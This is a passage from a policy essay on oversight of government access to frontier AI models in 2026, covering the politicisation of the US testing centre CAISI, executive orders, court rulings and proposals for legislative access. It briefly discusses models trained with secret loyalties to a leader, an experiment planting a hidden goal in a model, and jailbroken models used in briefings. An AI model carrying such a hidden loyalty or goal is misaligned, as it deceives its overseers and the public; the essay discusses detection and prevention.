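When agencies disagreed in 2026, the president's circle settled the disputes. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to a struggle for influence among people with access to Trump, including his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Wiles and Bessent later pressed the Commerce Department to help reopen access. CAISI appears to have tested the model days before it went offline, but its findings seem to have had little effect. This rivalry may have corrected a hasty decision, but it would not restrain a president who had already made up his mind.

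The earlier example can show how much this matters. The executive had a 20% chance of success once it had the models, and that figure had to fall to 12% for access not to add to the risk. Other agencies would therefore have to stop 40% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each agency has a 30% chance of exposing a misuse in time. One agency is not enough. Two agencies that act independently would expose it 51% of the time, which is:

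1 − (0.7 × 0.7) = 0.51

Now suppose a single order from the president might silence both agencies. If the chance of that is above about 22%, the two together fall short of 40%. If it is above 60%, adding more agencies cannot bring the total up to 40%.

A drafter may therefore do better to protect one agency from being silenced than to add another. If an order would silence all the agencies half the time, three agencies would expose a misuse 33% of the time. Adding a fourth would raise this to 38%, but making one of the three impossible to silence would raise it to 48%.

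### Who does what under Executive Order 14409

The text published by the White House divides the work among three departments and several advisers.

| Official | Role in designing the test and framework | Role in deciding which models are covered |
|---|---|---|
| NSA director | Joint designer, for the Pentagon | Makes the decision |
| Treasury Secretary | Joint designer | None stated |
| CISA director | Joint designer, for Homeland Security | Adviser |
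| National Cyber Director, in the White House | Adviser, for the chief of staff | Adviser |
| President's assistant for science and technology | Adviser | Adviser |
| NIST director | Adviser, through the Commerce Secretary | None stated |

Ropes & Gray stresses that the final decision belongs to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST, whose staff include the government's main model testers. The lobbying firm BGR noticed that the May draft had the designers consult NIST's director directly, while the signed order has them go through the Commerce Secretary. This lets a cabinet member filter what the scientists say before the other departments hear it.

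The advisers have no veto, and the NSA director can decide alone whether a model is covered. Each of the three joint designers could have delayed the framework in the summer, but the order gives them no continuing say over how officials use a particular model. The unpublished framework may give them one. Axios's sources said that several officials take part in each review, which would help protect against one rogue official but much less against a president who could instruct all of them.

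The order does not require anyone to report to Congress, a court or the public. It allows officials to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, understood this to mean that the NSA director decides when. On that reading, the director both assesses the models and chooses who outside the government learns the results.

The president can dismiss the civilian heads and advisers and can remove the NSA director, a serving general, from his post. Any of them could refuse an instruction, resign and speak publicly about matters that are not classified. Legislators could also summon them. But these checks are general features of US government, and the order does not make them easier to use.

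### The testing centre moves closer to the White House

CAISI's recent history shows that political officials can easily control a testing body without abolishing it. In April 2026, the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that officials had realised he used to work for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, the Commerce Department confirmed to Axios. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then took over as acting head.

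In June the administration also told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among the officials who gave the instruction, according to Gizmodo's account of the Wall Street Journal's reporting. Budd (2026) asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science and technology office, to let the centre publish where possible. He supported the NSA's involvement but argued that published findings help other researchers. He sent only a copy to the Commerce Secretary, who is formally in charge of the centre.

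Security concerns could justify withholding some results on hacking, but hardly findings on political bias. In an August letter to Lutnick, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna complained that CAISI no longer published findings on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models, although the administration had told it to study them in its own AI Action Plan (Khanna, 2026).

However, Khanna's letter also quotes a July assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 that appeared on NIST's website. CAISI had made the assessment with the UK's AI Security Institute. There is no public evidence that British involvement led to its publication, but a joint test leaves a copy of the results with people whom a US president cannot fire, which makes the results harder to hide.

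By October the administration had renamed the centre CAISSI. On 12 October Reuters, citing The Information, said that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre.

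ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November, describes requests for CAISSI staff to report informally to a White House office. These requests suggest a looser arrangement. The story relied on two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions. Critics feared that political officials might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought a closer connection to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and money.

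The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI. It said in a statement that Trump had formally established a "Super Intelligence Force", his name for a new AI task force, and had asked his science advisers for a report on AI's risks.

The argument for moving the testers closer to the White House is reasonable, because a centre cannot prevent much harm if nobody listens to it, and the June decisions suggest that few people listened to CAISI. Neither news report describes anyone changing a test result. But when reporting is informal, an aide could ask a tester by phone to soften a finding, and there may be no written instruction for an inspector or a court to examine later. A drafter could allow White House briefings if the centre first files its finding where the White House cannot edit it.

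The new task force brings other agencies under closer central direction too. According to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), Clayton leads it, its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and it reports to Trump and Wiles. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) adds Vice President JD Vance and Bessent to the list. Coordination is an ordinary reason to create such a group, but the group also lets the president instruct, through one body, several agencies that might otherwise check one another.

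### What the Supreme Court decided about dismissal

Until recently, a drafter who wanted to create an independent US agency could have copied the Federal Trade Commission. Congress had given its five commissioners seven-year terms and allowed a president to dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025, Trump dismissed two of them without alleging any of these grounds. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the restriction was unconstitutional. In line with the unitary executive theory, the majority reasoned that a president must be able to dismiss at will anyone who exercises executive power on his behalf.

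The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions at will. The Court considers it an executive act to write rules for private parties, decide cases against them or sue them. That reasoning would almost certainly cover a new AI regulator that could keep a company's model off the market.

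The ruling leaves some room for independence:

- **The Federal Reserve.** On the same day, the Court upheld protection for the central bank's governors because of its "distinct historical tradition". A new AI agency has no such history.
- **Bodies that only investigate.** The majority contrasted executive power with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may merely help Congress to legislate. It did not decide whether officials who hold only such powers can have protection.
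- **Lower-ranking officers.** The Court did not say whether a president can directly dismiss officers whom a department head appoints, or how far Congress may protect them.

The exception for investigators is the most promising for a testing centre. An agency that tested models with companies' consent and reported its findings might keep a director protected from removal. But the director would probably lose that protection if Congress let the agency order companies to do anything. A US drafter may therefore have to choose between giving a testing agency authority and keeping it independent, and could reasonably create one agency of each kind.

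Ordinary staff have more protection from dismissal than agency heads, but they may soon lose it. Gillian Metzger, a Columbia law professor quoted in the ABA Journal, called the majority's language "exceptionally broad" and noted that it made no exception for the civil service. Other precedents still protect those employees, but if courts weakened those precedents, the engineers who read the logs would be as easy to dismiss as their directors.

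### Safeguards that still work when the president can dismiss people

#### Fixed terms and separate budgets

In the United States, a fixed term alone gives a testing director little independence from the president. The *Slaughter* majority recalls that in 1789 James Madison proposed a Comptroller of the Treasury who would serve for a set number of years "unless sooner removed by the President". The official would have depended on the president to stay in office and on the Senate for another term. Such a term would give legislators a regular chance to question a testing director, but they could not stop the president from dismissing a good one. In countries whose constitutions allow protection from dismissal, a term that outlasts an election would give the director much more independence.

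A legislature can more easily protect funding. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its UK counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press. Transformer put the 2026 total at about $15 million, counting half of a two-year loan. With so little money, the centre may have to rely on the companies it tests, and Anthropic has already offered to supply computing power for testers' research. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill before the House of Representatives, would raise the budget to $20 million and write the centre's duties into law. A separate draft bill would authorise $100 million.

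Writing the centre into law would stop a president from abolishing it with a memo, but he could still dismiss its leaders or leave their posts empty. Some legislators have discussed moving it to the Energy, State or War department. Moving it to the War Department would put the testers under the same secretary as the NSA and the armed forces, so the NSA's decisions would have one fewer independent check.

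#### Inspectors general

An inspector general investigates abuse inside an agency and reports to both its head and Congress. Under the Inspector General Act, an agency head who receives a report of an especially serious problem must pass it to Congress within seven days, which makes this one of the fastest formal channels in the US executive.

But the inspector general has to discover the problem first, usually through a complaint or an audit. The Defense Secretary can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from investigating sensitive intelligence matters, but must explain the decision to Congress. A president can dismiss an inspector general after giving Congress 30 days' notice and reasons. In January 2025, Trump dismissed more than a dozen without that notice. A federal judge later ruled that he had broken the law, but did not reinstate them.

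A drafter can fix the problem of discovery more easily than the problem of dismissal. The rule could send usage logs to the inspector general automatically, along with an alert whenever a new office gets access, so nobody inside the agency has to risk complaining.

#### A duty to record dissent

Joint assessments tend to hide disagreement among agencies. A rule could require each agency to write its own conclusion before seeing the others', and to keep that conclusion on file even if the agencies later agree on a common text.

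US intelligence agencies have long recorded dissent. In October 2002, a joint estimate concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed in writing, and Energy Department experts doubted that the aluminium tubes Iraq was buying were meant for enriching uranium. The Energy Department experts were right about the tubes because they knew the technology. The United States still invaded Iraq, and the record of dissent was most useful to those who later investigated the error. To help stop a misuse of AI, a record of dissent would need to reach somebody outside the chain of command in time to act.

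#### Approval by two agencies

A rule could require two agencies to approve sensitive uses, such as running a model without safeguards outside a test or moving it to a new office. The agencies should belong to different departments, because the NSA and another Pentagon office would both answer to the Defense Secretary. The software should also prevent the model from running until both agencies have entered their credentials. Otherwise staff in a hurry can skip the second approval.

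If two agencies must approve access, a president could order both to approve, or dismiss an official who refused. In October 1973 Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned instead, and his deputy also refused and left. The third official in line carried out the order, but the refusals had made it a public scandal within hours. Two-agency approval can have the same effect if the officials who refuse can tell people what they refused to do.

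The rule can also make dismissal less useful. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can still require a commission to have a quorum before it acts. If a president dismisses too many members, the commission can do nothing. This is a serious defect in a regulator, but an advantage when the action is using a dangerous model. A drafter could apply the same idea by accepting approvals only from Senate-confirmed officials. If the president dismissed an official who refused, the use would then remain unauthorised until the Senate confirmed a successor. An exception for urgent defence against a cyberattack would need a short time limit, or it would become the normal route.

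### The UK and EU bodies

The UK's AI Security Institute is part of a government department and, like CAISSI, has no direct power over companies. Transformer judges it more effective than CAISSI. It has more than three times CAISSI's staff and works with other agencies such as the National Cyber Security Centre. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that the institute found and none that CAISSI found.

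The institute's influence depends partly on its closeness to the people it might need to check. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became its interim director. These connections help warnings reach ministers, but they would be a problem if the prime minister's office misused a model, because the person best placed to notice might also be one of its advisers. The companies' documents provide some protection, since a vulnerability the developer has published is no longer a government secret. But these documents cover flaws in the models, not how officials use them.

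The EU's AI Office has much stronger powers over companies than CAISI does, but it is also part of an executive, the European Commission. Its staff work for the commissioners whose decisions they prepare. Unlike CAISI, it does not answer to a national leader. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, so a French president or a German chancellor could not lawfully order the office to suppress a finding.

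This means the AI Office might be able to provide evidence of some misuse by a national government, but not all of it. The AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the office would probably learn nothing about an intelligence agency's private use of a model. The Commission could also misuse its own access, and this would be harder to discover because it can have a company switch off logging during an evaluation.

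### Naming the person who would find out

A drafter can test any division of access by trying to name one official whom the leader can neither dismiss nor instruct and who would learn of a misuse within days. Speed matters because a model can search a legislator's finances or prepare a cyberattack in hours, while an annual audit might find the evidence only a year later.

The published US order does not pass the test. The NSA director, the acting head of CAISSI and the White House advisers all answer to the president. An inspector general has a duty to report misuse to Congress but may not learn of it in time, and the president can dismiss the inspector general too. A company's security staff might see misuse in their logs if the model runs on the company's servers, but they are not officials and would see nothing if the agency ran its own copy. The British institute also fails, because its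 staff work for ministers. The EU's AI Office could pass the test when a national government misuses a model, but only outside national security and only if somebody sent it the records.

The result in the United States would change only if the logs were sent automatically, within days, to someone who works for the legislature or the courts. Adding another executive agency to the order would not change it.

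## Giving the legislature its own access

A legislature is a natural choice to review usage logs outside the executive branch because it controls the budget, can question officials in public, and includes parties that want the leader to lose the next election. But legislators who have never tested or used a model would depend on the executive to explain what the logs mean.

### Briefings, demonstrations, testing and equal access

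A drafter can give legislators access at four levels.

| Level | What legislators can do | What they still cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Briefings | Hear officials or company staff describe a model, and question them | Check whether the answers are true |
| Demonstrations | Watch the model perform tasks | Know how it performs on tasks the presenters did not choose |
| Technical body | Have their own experts test the model and contradict an agency's findings | Use the model for their own work |
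| Equal access | Use the same model as the officials they oversee, at the same time and with the same permissions | Discover a secret loyalty, unless experts also test the model |

A technical body and equal access solve different problems. The body's testers may discover that a model favours the president, but their report will not help a committee with two days to answer a long legal opinion written with AI's help. Committee staff with equal access could answer the opinion, but they might not notice if the model left out the best argument against the president.

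### What Congress received in 2026

Congress mostly received briefings. In April, OpenAI and Anthropic each gave a classified briefing to House Homeland Security Committee staff, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. In a separate session, members saw how someone could use jailbroken models to plan a bombing or a school shooting. Andy Ogles, the Republican who chairs the committee's cybersecurity panel, said afterwards that "Congress is light years behind".

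On 13 May, Anthropic executives showed the committee Mythos finding and reasoning through software flaws. A committee aide quoted in Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* called it one of the first live demonstrations to Congress. CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos* reported that the committee's top Democrat, Bennie Thompson, missed the session, as did Ogles and the top Democrat on his panel. Committee Democrats also asked for a classified briefing.

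The aide concluded from the demonstration that federal agencies urgently needed access to the most advanced models. That may be right, but it also suited Anthropic, which chose what to show and was in a dispute with the Pentagon over government use of its products. Members asked which agencies were already using Mythos, but it is unclear from public accounts of the meeting whether they got a full answer.

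Briefings were least useful when the executive acted suddenly. On 16 June, four days after Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, CyberScoop asked members of Congress about it for *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration’s Anthropic order*. Mike Rounds, the Republican who chairs the Senate Armed Services panel on cybersecurity, had not yet received a briefing on the reasoning. Angus King, an independent senator who sits with the Democrats, had not seen a full justification. Rounds belongs to the president's party, so the administration had not left out only its opponents.

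Two days later, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick 12 questions and requested answers by 26 June. They asked who had tested the models, whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, and who would decide when to restore access (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They offered to hold a classified meeting if necessary. Duncan noted in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions* (2026) that the government had still given no official explanation.

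Kessler gave some answers in mid-July, about five weeks after the directive, at a House hearing on his bureau's budget. According to S&P Global, he said CAISI, not his bureau, assesses models for the Commerce Department. He would not confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House before the letter went out. The controls had ended before the hearing, so legislators could no longer influence the decision.

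In August, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its standards and legal authority for restricting models. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026) requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. According to CyberScoop, the senators also wrote that the executive must keep Congress "fully apprised" when it uses powers Congress has delegated.

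Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, was one of the signers (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). The head of the NSA had briefed him and the committee's chairman on Mythos in the spring, but Warner evidently did not learn from that briefing how officials would decide whether to restrict such a model. A rule on briefings should therefore cover officials' plans for a model as well as its capabilities.

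In October, two Democratic senators were still asking how much industry had influenced the unpublished framework (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

### What the midterm elections change

During 2026, Democrats in Congress could not compel answers to their questions because a minority party cannot issue subpoenas (National Law Review). In June, Elizabeth Warren, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee (2026), had to urge its chairman to call Lutnick and Bessent to a hearing on AI policy. In August, House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions and sought sworn testimony from the heads of AI companies, which only the Republican Speaker could arrange (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*).

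In November the Democrats won both chambers. They will have at least 258 of the 435 House seats, according to the Associated Press's *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992* (2026), and 55 of the 100 Senate seats, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). From 3 January 2027 they can call hearings and issue subpoenas. WilmerHale expects them to ask how CAISSI's mission has changed, whether staff changes have affected its independence, and how the Pentagon uses AI in planning.

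The Democrats still cannot pass a state-access law alone. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) points out that Trump keeps his veto. Overriding it takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if every member voted, the Democrats would need about 32 Republicans in the House and 12 in the Senate. They would also have to choose between AI oversight and other investigations. The statements from 22 and 23 November in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) concern the chip company Nvidia and officials' dealings with it.

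A subpoena can also take years to produce testimony. In April 2019, a House committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel. The administration resisted in court, and McGahn did not testify until June 2021, after Trump had left office. An investigation that long could establish what officials did with a model, but several newer generations would have appeared by then. Regular access would let Congress begin with its own knowledge of the model instead of waiting for a witness.

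### An evaluator that answers to Congress

The Foundation for American Innovation proposes an evaluator outside the executive branch. It argues that the NSA, the Commerce Department and other agencies have good reason to look for a model that secretly favours its developer or a foreign government, but much less reason to look for one that favours the president they work for. An executive branch that tests models can also influence how companies train them.

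The foundation wants Congress to put the evaluator in the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, or in a new body with similar protection. A law would authorise the evaluator to test both the models that the government uses and the commercial models on which most government offices rely. Its staff would attack the models in tests to find out whether they put any official above the law and the Constitution. The staff would report to Congress and publish what they could.

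In another version of the essay, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman suggest reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science until legislators stopped funding it in 1995. The GAO would probably be quicker to equip because it already has investigators and a legal right to many agency records.

The GAO also does well on the test of whether the leader can dismiss or instruct the official in charge. The president appoints its head, the Comptroller General, to a 15-year term with the Senate's consent, but only Congress can start a removal, through impeachment or a joint resolution. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that someone whom Congress can remove in this way cannot exercise executive power. An evaluator at the GAO could test models and publish a warning, but could not order a company to withdraw a model.

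A drafter would need to fix two gaps in the proposal:

- **Models that officials are only reviewing.** An unreleased model is neither a commercial product nor, strictly speaking, a model that the government uses. The law should cover any model to which the executive has access, starting on the day that access begins.
- **Intelligence records.** The GAO can sue an agency that withholds records, but not if the president has designated the activity as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. The NSA could rely on that exception, so the law should require the company to give the evaluator the model directly.

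#### Why companies might cooperate

Companies might welcome such an evaluator because it would help them resist pressure. If an official asked a company to make a model secretly loyal to the president, the company could truthfully reply that outside testers would find out. The foundation thinks that officials who expected this answer would be less likely to ask.

The strength of this reply depends on the quality of the tests. In one experiment that the foundation describes, researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked several teams to find it. Only the teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while a team that could only ask the model questions failed. A company that welcomed the evaluator but refused it this access would gain a good reputation without providing much protection.

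The foundation suggests that independent researchers start testing commercial models before Congress acts. If such tests became normal, a later decision to shut the testers out would attract attention. But independent researchers could not examine a model that only a company and the executive branch had access to.

### What equal access would require

Congressional staff already use AI widely. A Washington Post investigation, republished in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, found that both chambers allow Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini for official work, and that the House also allows Claude. The House bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot, and staff use about half of them. One subcommittee used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and help write the questions. People familiar with House operations said the rapid adoption was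 partly an effort to keep pace with the executive branch.

This is useful, but it falls short of equal access. Staff get a model only after its public release, by which time officials may have had a less restricted version for a month or more. An agency could also run thousands of copies at once, while a congressional office has a handful of ordinary accounts.

Even the safeguards on released products can interfere with oversight. The House's version of Copilot refuses requests to criticise a politician or party. That may prevent some misuse of public money, but a committee investigating a president needs help criticising him.

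For equal access, a rule would need to require at least the following:

1. The company gives the model to the legislature directly, on the same day as the executive, so that no agency can delay it.
2. If officials get a version with fewer safeguards, or later receive new permissions, the legislature gets the same.
3. Legislators have enough computing power to do comparable work.
4. The executive cannot read what they ask the model.

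The last condition matters because a president who could read a committee's questions would know what the committee suspected. The condition also rules out running the legislature's copy on an agency's servers.

Staff could then do the same kinds of work that might give a president an advantage. They could search statutes for powers a president might revive, compare an agency's spending with its reports, or look for weak points in the legislature's own networks.

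Ordinary committee staff would not need every AI ability. Forethought distinguishes general reasoning and strategy, which it wants companies to share widely, from powerful hacking abilities, which it says defenders should use under close monitoring by several people. A legislature could give its committees the reasoning and strategy abilities and leave the hacking abilities to a small security team with members from different parties. The legislature as a whole would still have equal access, because the team would have the same tools as the executive's hackers.

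### Access for the opposition

A legislature cannot check a leader if only the leader's allies control its access to frontier AI. Forethought says that developers should share capabilities among several groups and that government AI should not serve partisan interests. In a legislature, following the second recommendation means including all major parties.

The earlier invented example shows how much this matters. There, the executive's chance of success was 20% without legislative access and 8% with it, and state access added to the total risk above 12%. Suppose now that only the majority gets the model and that it never uses it against a leader from its own party. If that party controls the whole legislature for a share *p* of the time, the break-even point is:

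*p* × 20% + (1 − *p*) × 8% = 12%, so *p* = 1/3

One party held the US presidency and both chambers of Congress for about 14 of the 46 years from January 1981 to January 2027. That is only 31% of the time, but a president who wanted to seize power could wait for such a period. In a parliamentary system, the government usually depends on a majority in the legislature, so *p* is close to 1 and giving access only to the majority would do almost nothing.

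The rule should therefore give access to parties according to their seats and leave officials no discretion to exclude one. Each party also needs private accounts, since a majority that could read the opposition's questions might pass them to the president. Staff clearances are a less obvious problem. Members of Congress can see classified material because of their office, but their staff need clearances from executive agencies. A deadline for clearance decisions and a reserve of cleared staff in the legislature's own technical body would make it harder for the executive to leave the opposition without help.

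### Lessons from intelligence oversight

Congress has faced a similar problem with the intelligence agencies, which also have secret abilities that a president could turn against opponents. For decades it asked them few questions. In January 1975, after press reports of domestic spying, the Senate created a committee of six Democrats and five Republicans to investigate them, chaired by Frank Church, a Democrat.

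The Church Committee's final report, published in 1976, found abuses under presidents of both parties. The CIA opened nearly 250,000 letters between 1953 and 1973. Three telegraph companies secretly gave the NSA millions of private telegrams from 1947 to 1975. The IRS kept intelligence files on more than 11,000 people and groups and started some tax investigations for political reasons.

The investigation led to reform. Both chambers created permanent intelligence committees, and in 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which requires a special court's approval for much surveillance inside the United States. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* cites that law as an example of a scandal making reform possible. But the committee uncovered the telegram programme almost 30 years after it began, and the companies had cooperated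 throughout. A president who used AI to weaken the courts or the legislature might leave no institution able to hold such an inquiry.

#### The duty to report covert action

Congress also required reports on secret operations while they were still running. In 1974 it required the president to approve each CIA covert action abroad and inform congressional committees "in a timely fashion". The next year, the CIA told legislators about its operation in Angola, newspapers reported on it, and Congress cut off the funding. Angola is the clearest success, because legislators learned of the operation early enough to end it.

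A decade later, the duty failed to keep Congress informed during the Iran–Contra affair. In January 1986, President Ronald Reagan approved secret arms sales to Iran and instructed the CIA's director not to tell Congress. Legislators learned of the sales in November, after a Lebanese magazine revealed them. The administration could argue that the phrase "timely fashion" allowed it to wait.

Congress tightened the rules in 1991. Under section 503 of the National Security Act, the president must now approve a covert action in writing and normally report it to the intelligence committees before it starts. The section also forbids covert action intended to influence politics or public opinion inside the United States. But section 503 would not require anyone to tell Congress that an agency had received a frontier model, because testing a model is not a covert action. A separate duty to keep the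 committees informed about intelligence activities might cover the NSA's use of a model, but not a Commerce Department decision to restrict one.

#### The Gang of Eight

In extraordinary circumstances, a president can limit a report on covert action to the "Gang of Eight": each party's leader in each chamber and its senior member on each intelligence committee. Half of them therefore come from the opposing party, even when the president's party controls Congress. This is a useful model for giving legislators access to frontier AI whether or not their party holds a majority.

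These members often can't do much with what they learn. After September 2001, the George W. Bush administration secretly authorised the NSA to collect some communications without warrants, and told only a few legislators. One of them was Jay Rockefeller, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. In July 2003 he sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter saying that he could not consult his staff or a lawyer. "I feel unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities," he wrote. He kept a sealed copy of the letter. The New York Times revealed the programme to the public in December 2005.

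The CIA was similarly slow to tell Congress about its interrogation programme. The Senate Intelligence Committee's 2014 study found that the agency first told the committee's leaders about its harsh methods in September 2002, after it had begun to use them. It told the other members only in September 2006, on the day President Bush publicly acknowledged the programme.

Committee staff used computers supplied by the CIA to read more than six million pages for the study. In 2014, the agency's inspector general found that five CIA employees had improperly accessed the committee's part of the network. A CIA review board later recommended no punishment. Legislators who test AI models need computers that the agencies they oversee do not control.

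Congress partly fixed the Gang of Eight system in 2010. When a president limits who receives a report on covert action, the other members of the intelligence committees must now receive a general description. A state-access rule could go further by letting each member who is briefed on a model bring a technical adviser and a lawyer, and by giving the full committee the information after a few days.

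### Objections to legislative access

#### Leaks

Secrets do leak from legislatures. In 1976, the Village Voice published much of a secret report by the Pike Committee, the House's counterpart to the Church Committee. A frontier model's weights, if stolen, could do more damage than a leaked report.

But legislators don't need to hold the weights. Staff could use the model through logged accounts on secure servers, so a careless or disloyal user could leak its answers but could not easily copy the model. The technical body does need deeper access to look for secret loyalties, but it could work at the developer's premises. This arrangement would add few places where a thief could steal the model. Someone with an account could still obtain instructions for an attack, which is another reason to limit hacking tools to a small team.

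#### Partisan misuse

One objection is that legislators might use an unreleased model to win elections. The Washington Post's reporting gives this some support. Most staff it interviewed did not know the rules on AI, one aide described his former office as "a free-for-all", and nobody could name anyone whom either chamber had disciplined for breaking the rules.

Excluding the legislature would not prevent partisan misuse, because the president's staff would have the same temptation and fewer rivals able to respond. It would be better to forbid campaign work on official accounts and have nonpartisan legislative staff review samples of the logs. They would look for campaign material without sharing a party's legal or investigative work with its opponents.

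#### Lack of expertise

Access is of little use to people who cannot interpret what they see. Courts have the same difficulty when they review expert agencies. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, quotes Justice John Paul Stevens's remark during a case about air pollution rules: "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

Caputo, a law professor, argues that AI could reduce this dependence by letting courts and legislators query huge records at much lower cost. AI can explain technical material and identify the assumptions behind an agency's conclusion. Forethought also recommends training, custom tools for legislators, and fellowships that bring technical experts into Congress.

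The main weakness of using AI in this way is that the legislature might rely on the same model whose loyalty is in doubt. Staff should put important questions to models from at least two companies and send serious disagreements between the answers to the technical body. This would not help if officials had influenced the companies in the same way, so legislators would still need some experts of their own.

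#### Slowness

Congress took weeks to get partial answers about the June directive. Committees will usually get information late if they have to schedule a hearing first.

Much of the delay comes from having to request access, so a law that gives testers the model automatically would let them begin without a vote or a chairman's permission. Forethought proposes software that would flag suspicious uses of government AI to congressional committees or a special court, and wants national security whistleblowers to be able to speak to Congress. Legislators would still be slow to decide what to do, but they could spend that time deliberating rather than gathering basic facts.

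#### A majority loyal to the leader

A majority that supports the leader could ignore a warning, cut the technical body's budget or repeal the access rule. Giving the opposition access would not prevent any of this, but it would force the majority to act in public and give opposition members evidence to show voters, judges and the few members of the leader's party who might change their minds.

Congress could protect opposition access somewhat better by putting it in a law as well as in each chamber's rules. A simple majority can change a chamber's rules, while repealing a law takes both chambers and the president. If the president's party controls both chambers, however, only public opinion and the courts remain to protect that access.

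### Thirty days with an unreleased model

Suppose a company gives a security agency a new model on day 0 and plans to release it to trusted partners on day 30. An aide to the president also gets an account on day 0, and uses the model to look through opposition senators' finances and search for old emergency powers. The opposition is a minority in both chambers, so it cannot issue subpoenas.

Suppose also that the agency must brief its overseers within seven days, the company gives a demonstration on day 7, and a technical body or a legislature with equal access gets the model on day 0. Each row shows what the opposition could know and do with only that level of access.

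| Level | By day 1 | By day 7 | By day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefings | Knows nothing and can do nothing | Knows the agency's account of the model; can ask questions | Knows whatever the agency has chosen to answer; can complain publicly about unclassified matters |
| Demonstrations | Knows nothing and can do nothing | Has seen some of what the model can do; can ask to see more | Can argue for limits from first-hand knowledge |
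| Technical body | Testers have the model and can begin | Knows the first results; can challenge false claims by the agency | Knows much more about the model's dangers and possible loyalties; can publish an unclassified warning |
| Equal access | Can start to check its own networks and list the powers a president might use | Can repair the worst flaws and draft replies to likely legal arguments | Has had the model as long as the aide; can have a court challenge ready |

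If the legislature gets only briefings or a demonstration, the aide has a week's lead before the opposition learns that the model exists. Equal access removes most of that lead. If the president announces an emergency on day 10, opposition lawyers may already have studied the statute he relies on.

None of the four levels would by itself reveal the aide's account. The technical body examines the model, and people with equal access see only their own use of it. The company may not know about the account either, because government contracts often forbid AI companies to keep data on how agencies use their models, according to Forethought. To discover the account, the opposition would need an automatic alert whenever a new office got access. It could then learn of the aide on day 1, ask the agency for the reason and seek the logs.

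The opposition still could not stop the aide on its own at any level. It would need a judge to order the use to end, public anger strong enough to make the president back down, or enough members of the president's party to form a majority. Early access would give it up to 30 days to persuade them before the model reached anyone else.

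## Limiting what officials can do with the models

The aide in the last example could use an unreleased model against opposition senators because no rule restricted what an account holder did with it. A drafter can put restrictions in the access rule, the contract with the developer, the model's training or the software that runs the model. A restriction gives little protection against a president who can remove it without anyone else's agreement, so the drafter should check who has the power to remove each one.

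### Permitted purposes and partisan use

A rule can list the purposes for which officials may use a model and forbid everything else, or allow everything except a few listed uses. A list of permitted purposes is safer because it also forbids misuse that nobody foresaw. Agencies will prefer a list of forbidden uses because they cannot predict what they will need next year. A drafter could require a list of permitted purposes until a model's general release, while officials have access that most people lack, and relax the rule afterwards.

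The list of permitted uses should name specific tasks and the offices that may carry them out, because a vague purpose such as "protecting critical infrastructure" might be used to justify reading the messages of activists who criticise a power company. If the list is part of a presidential order, the president can rewrite it in a day.

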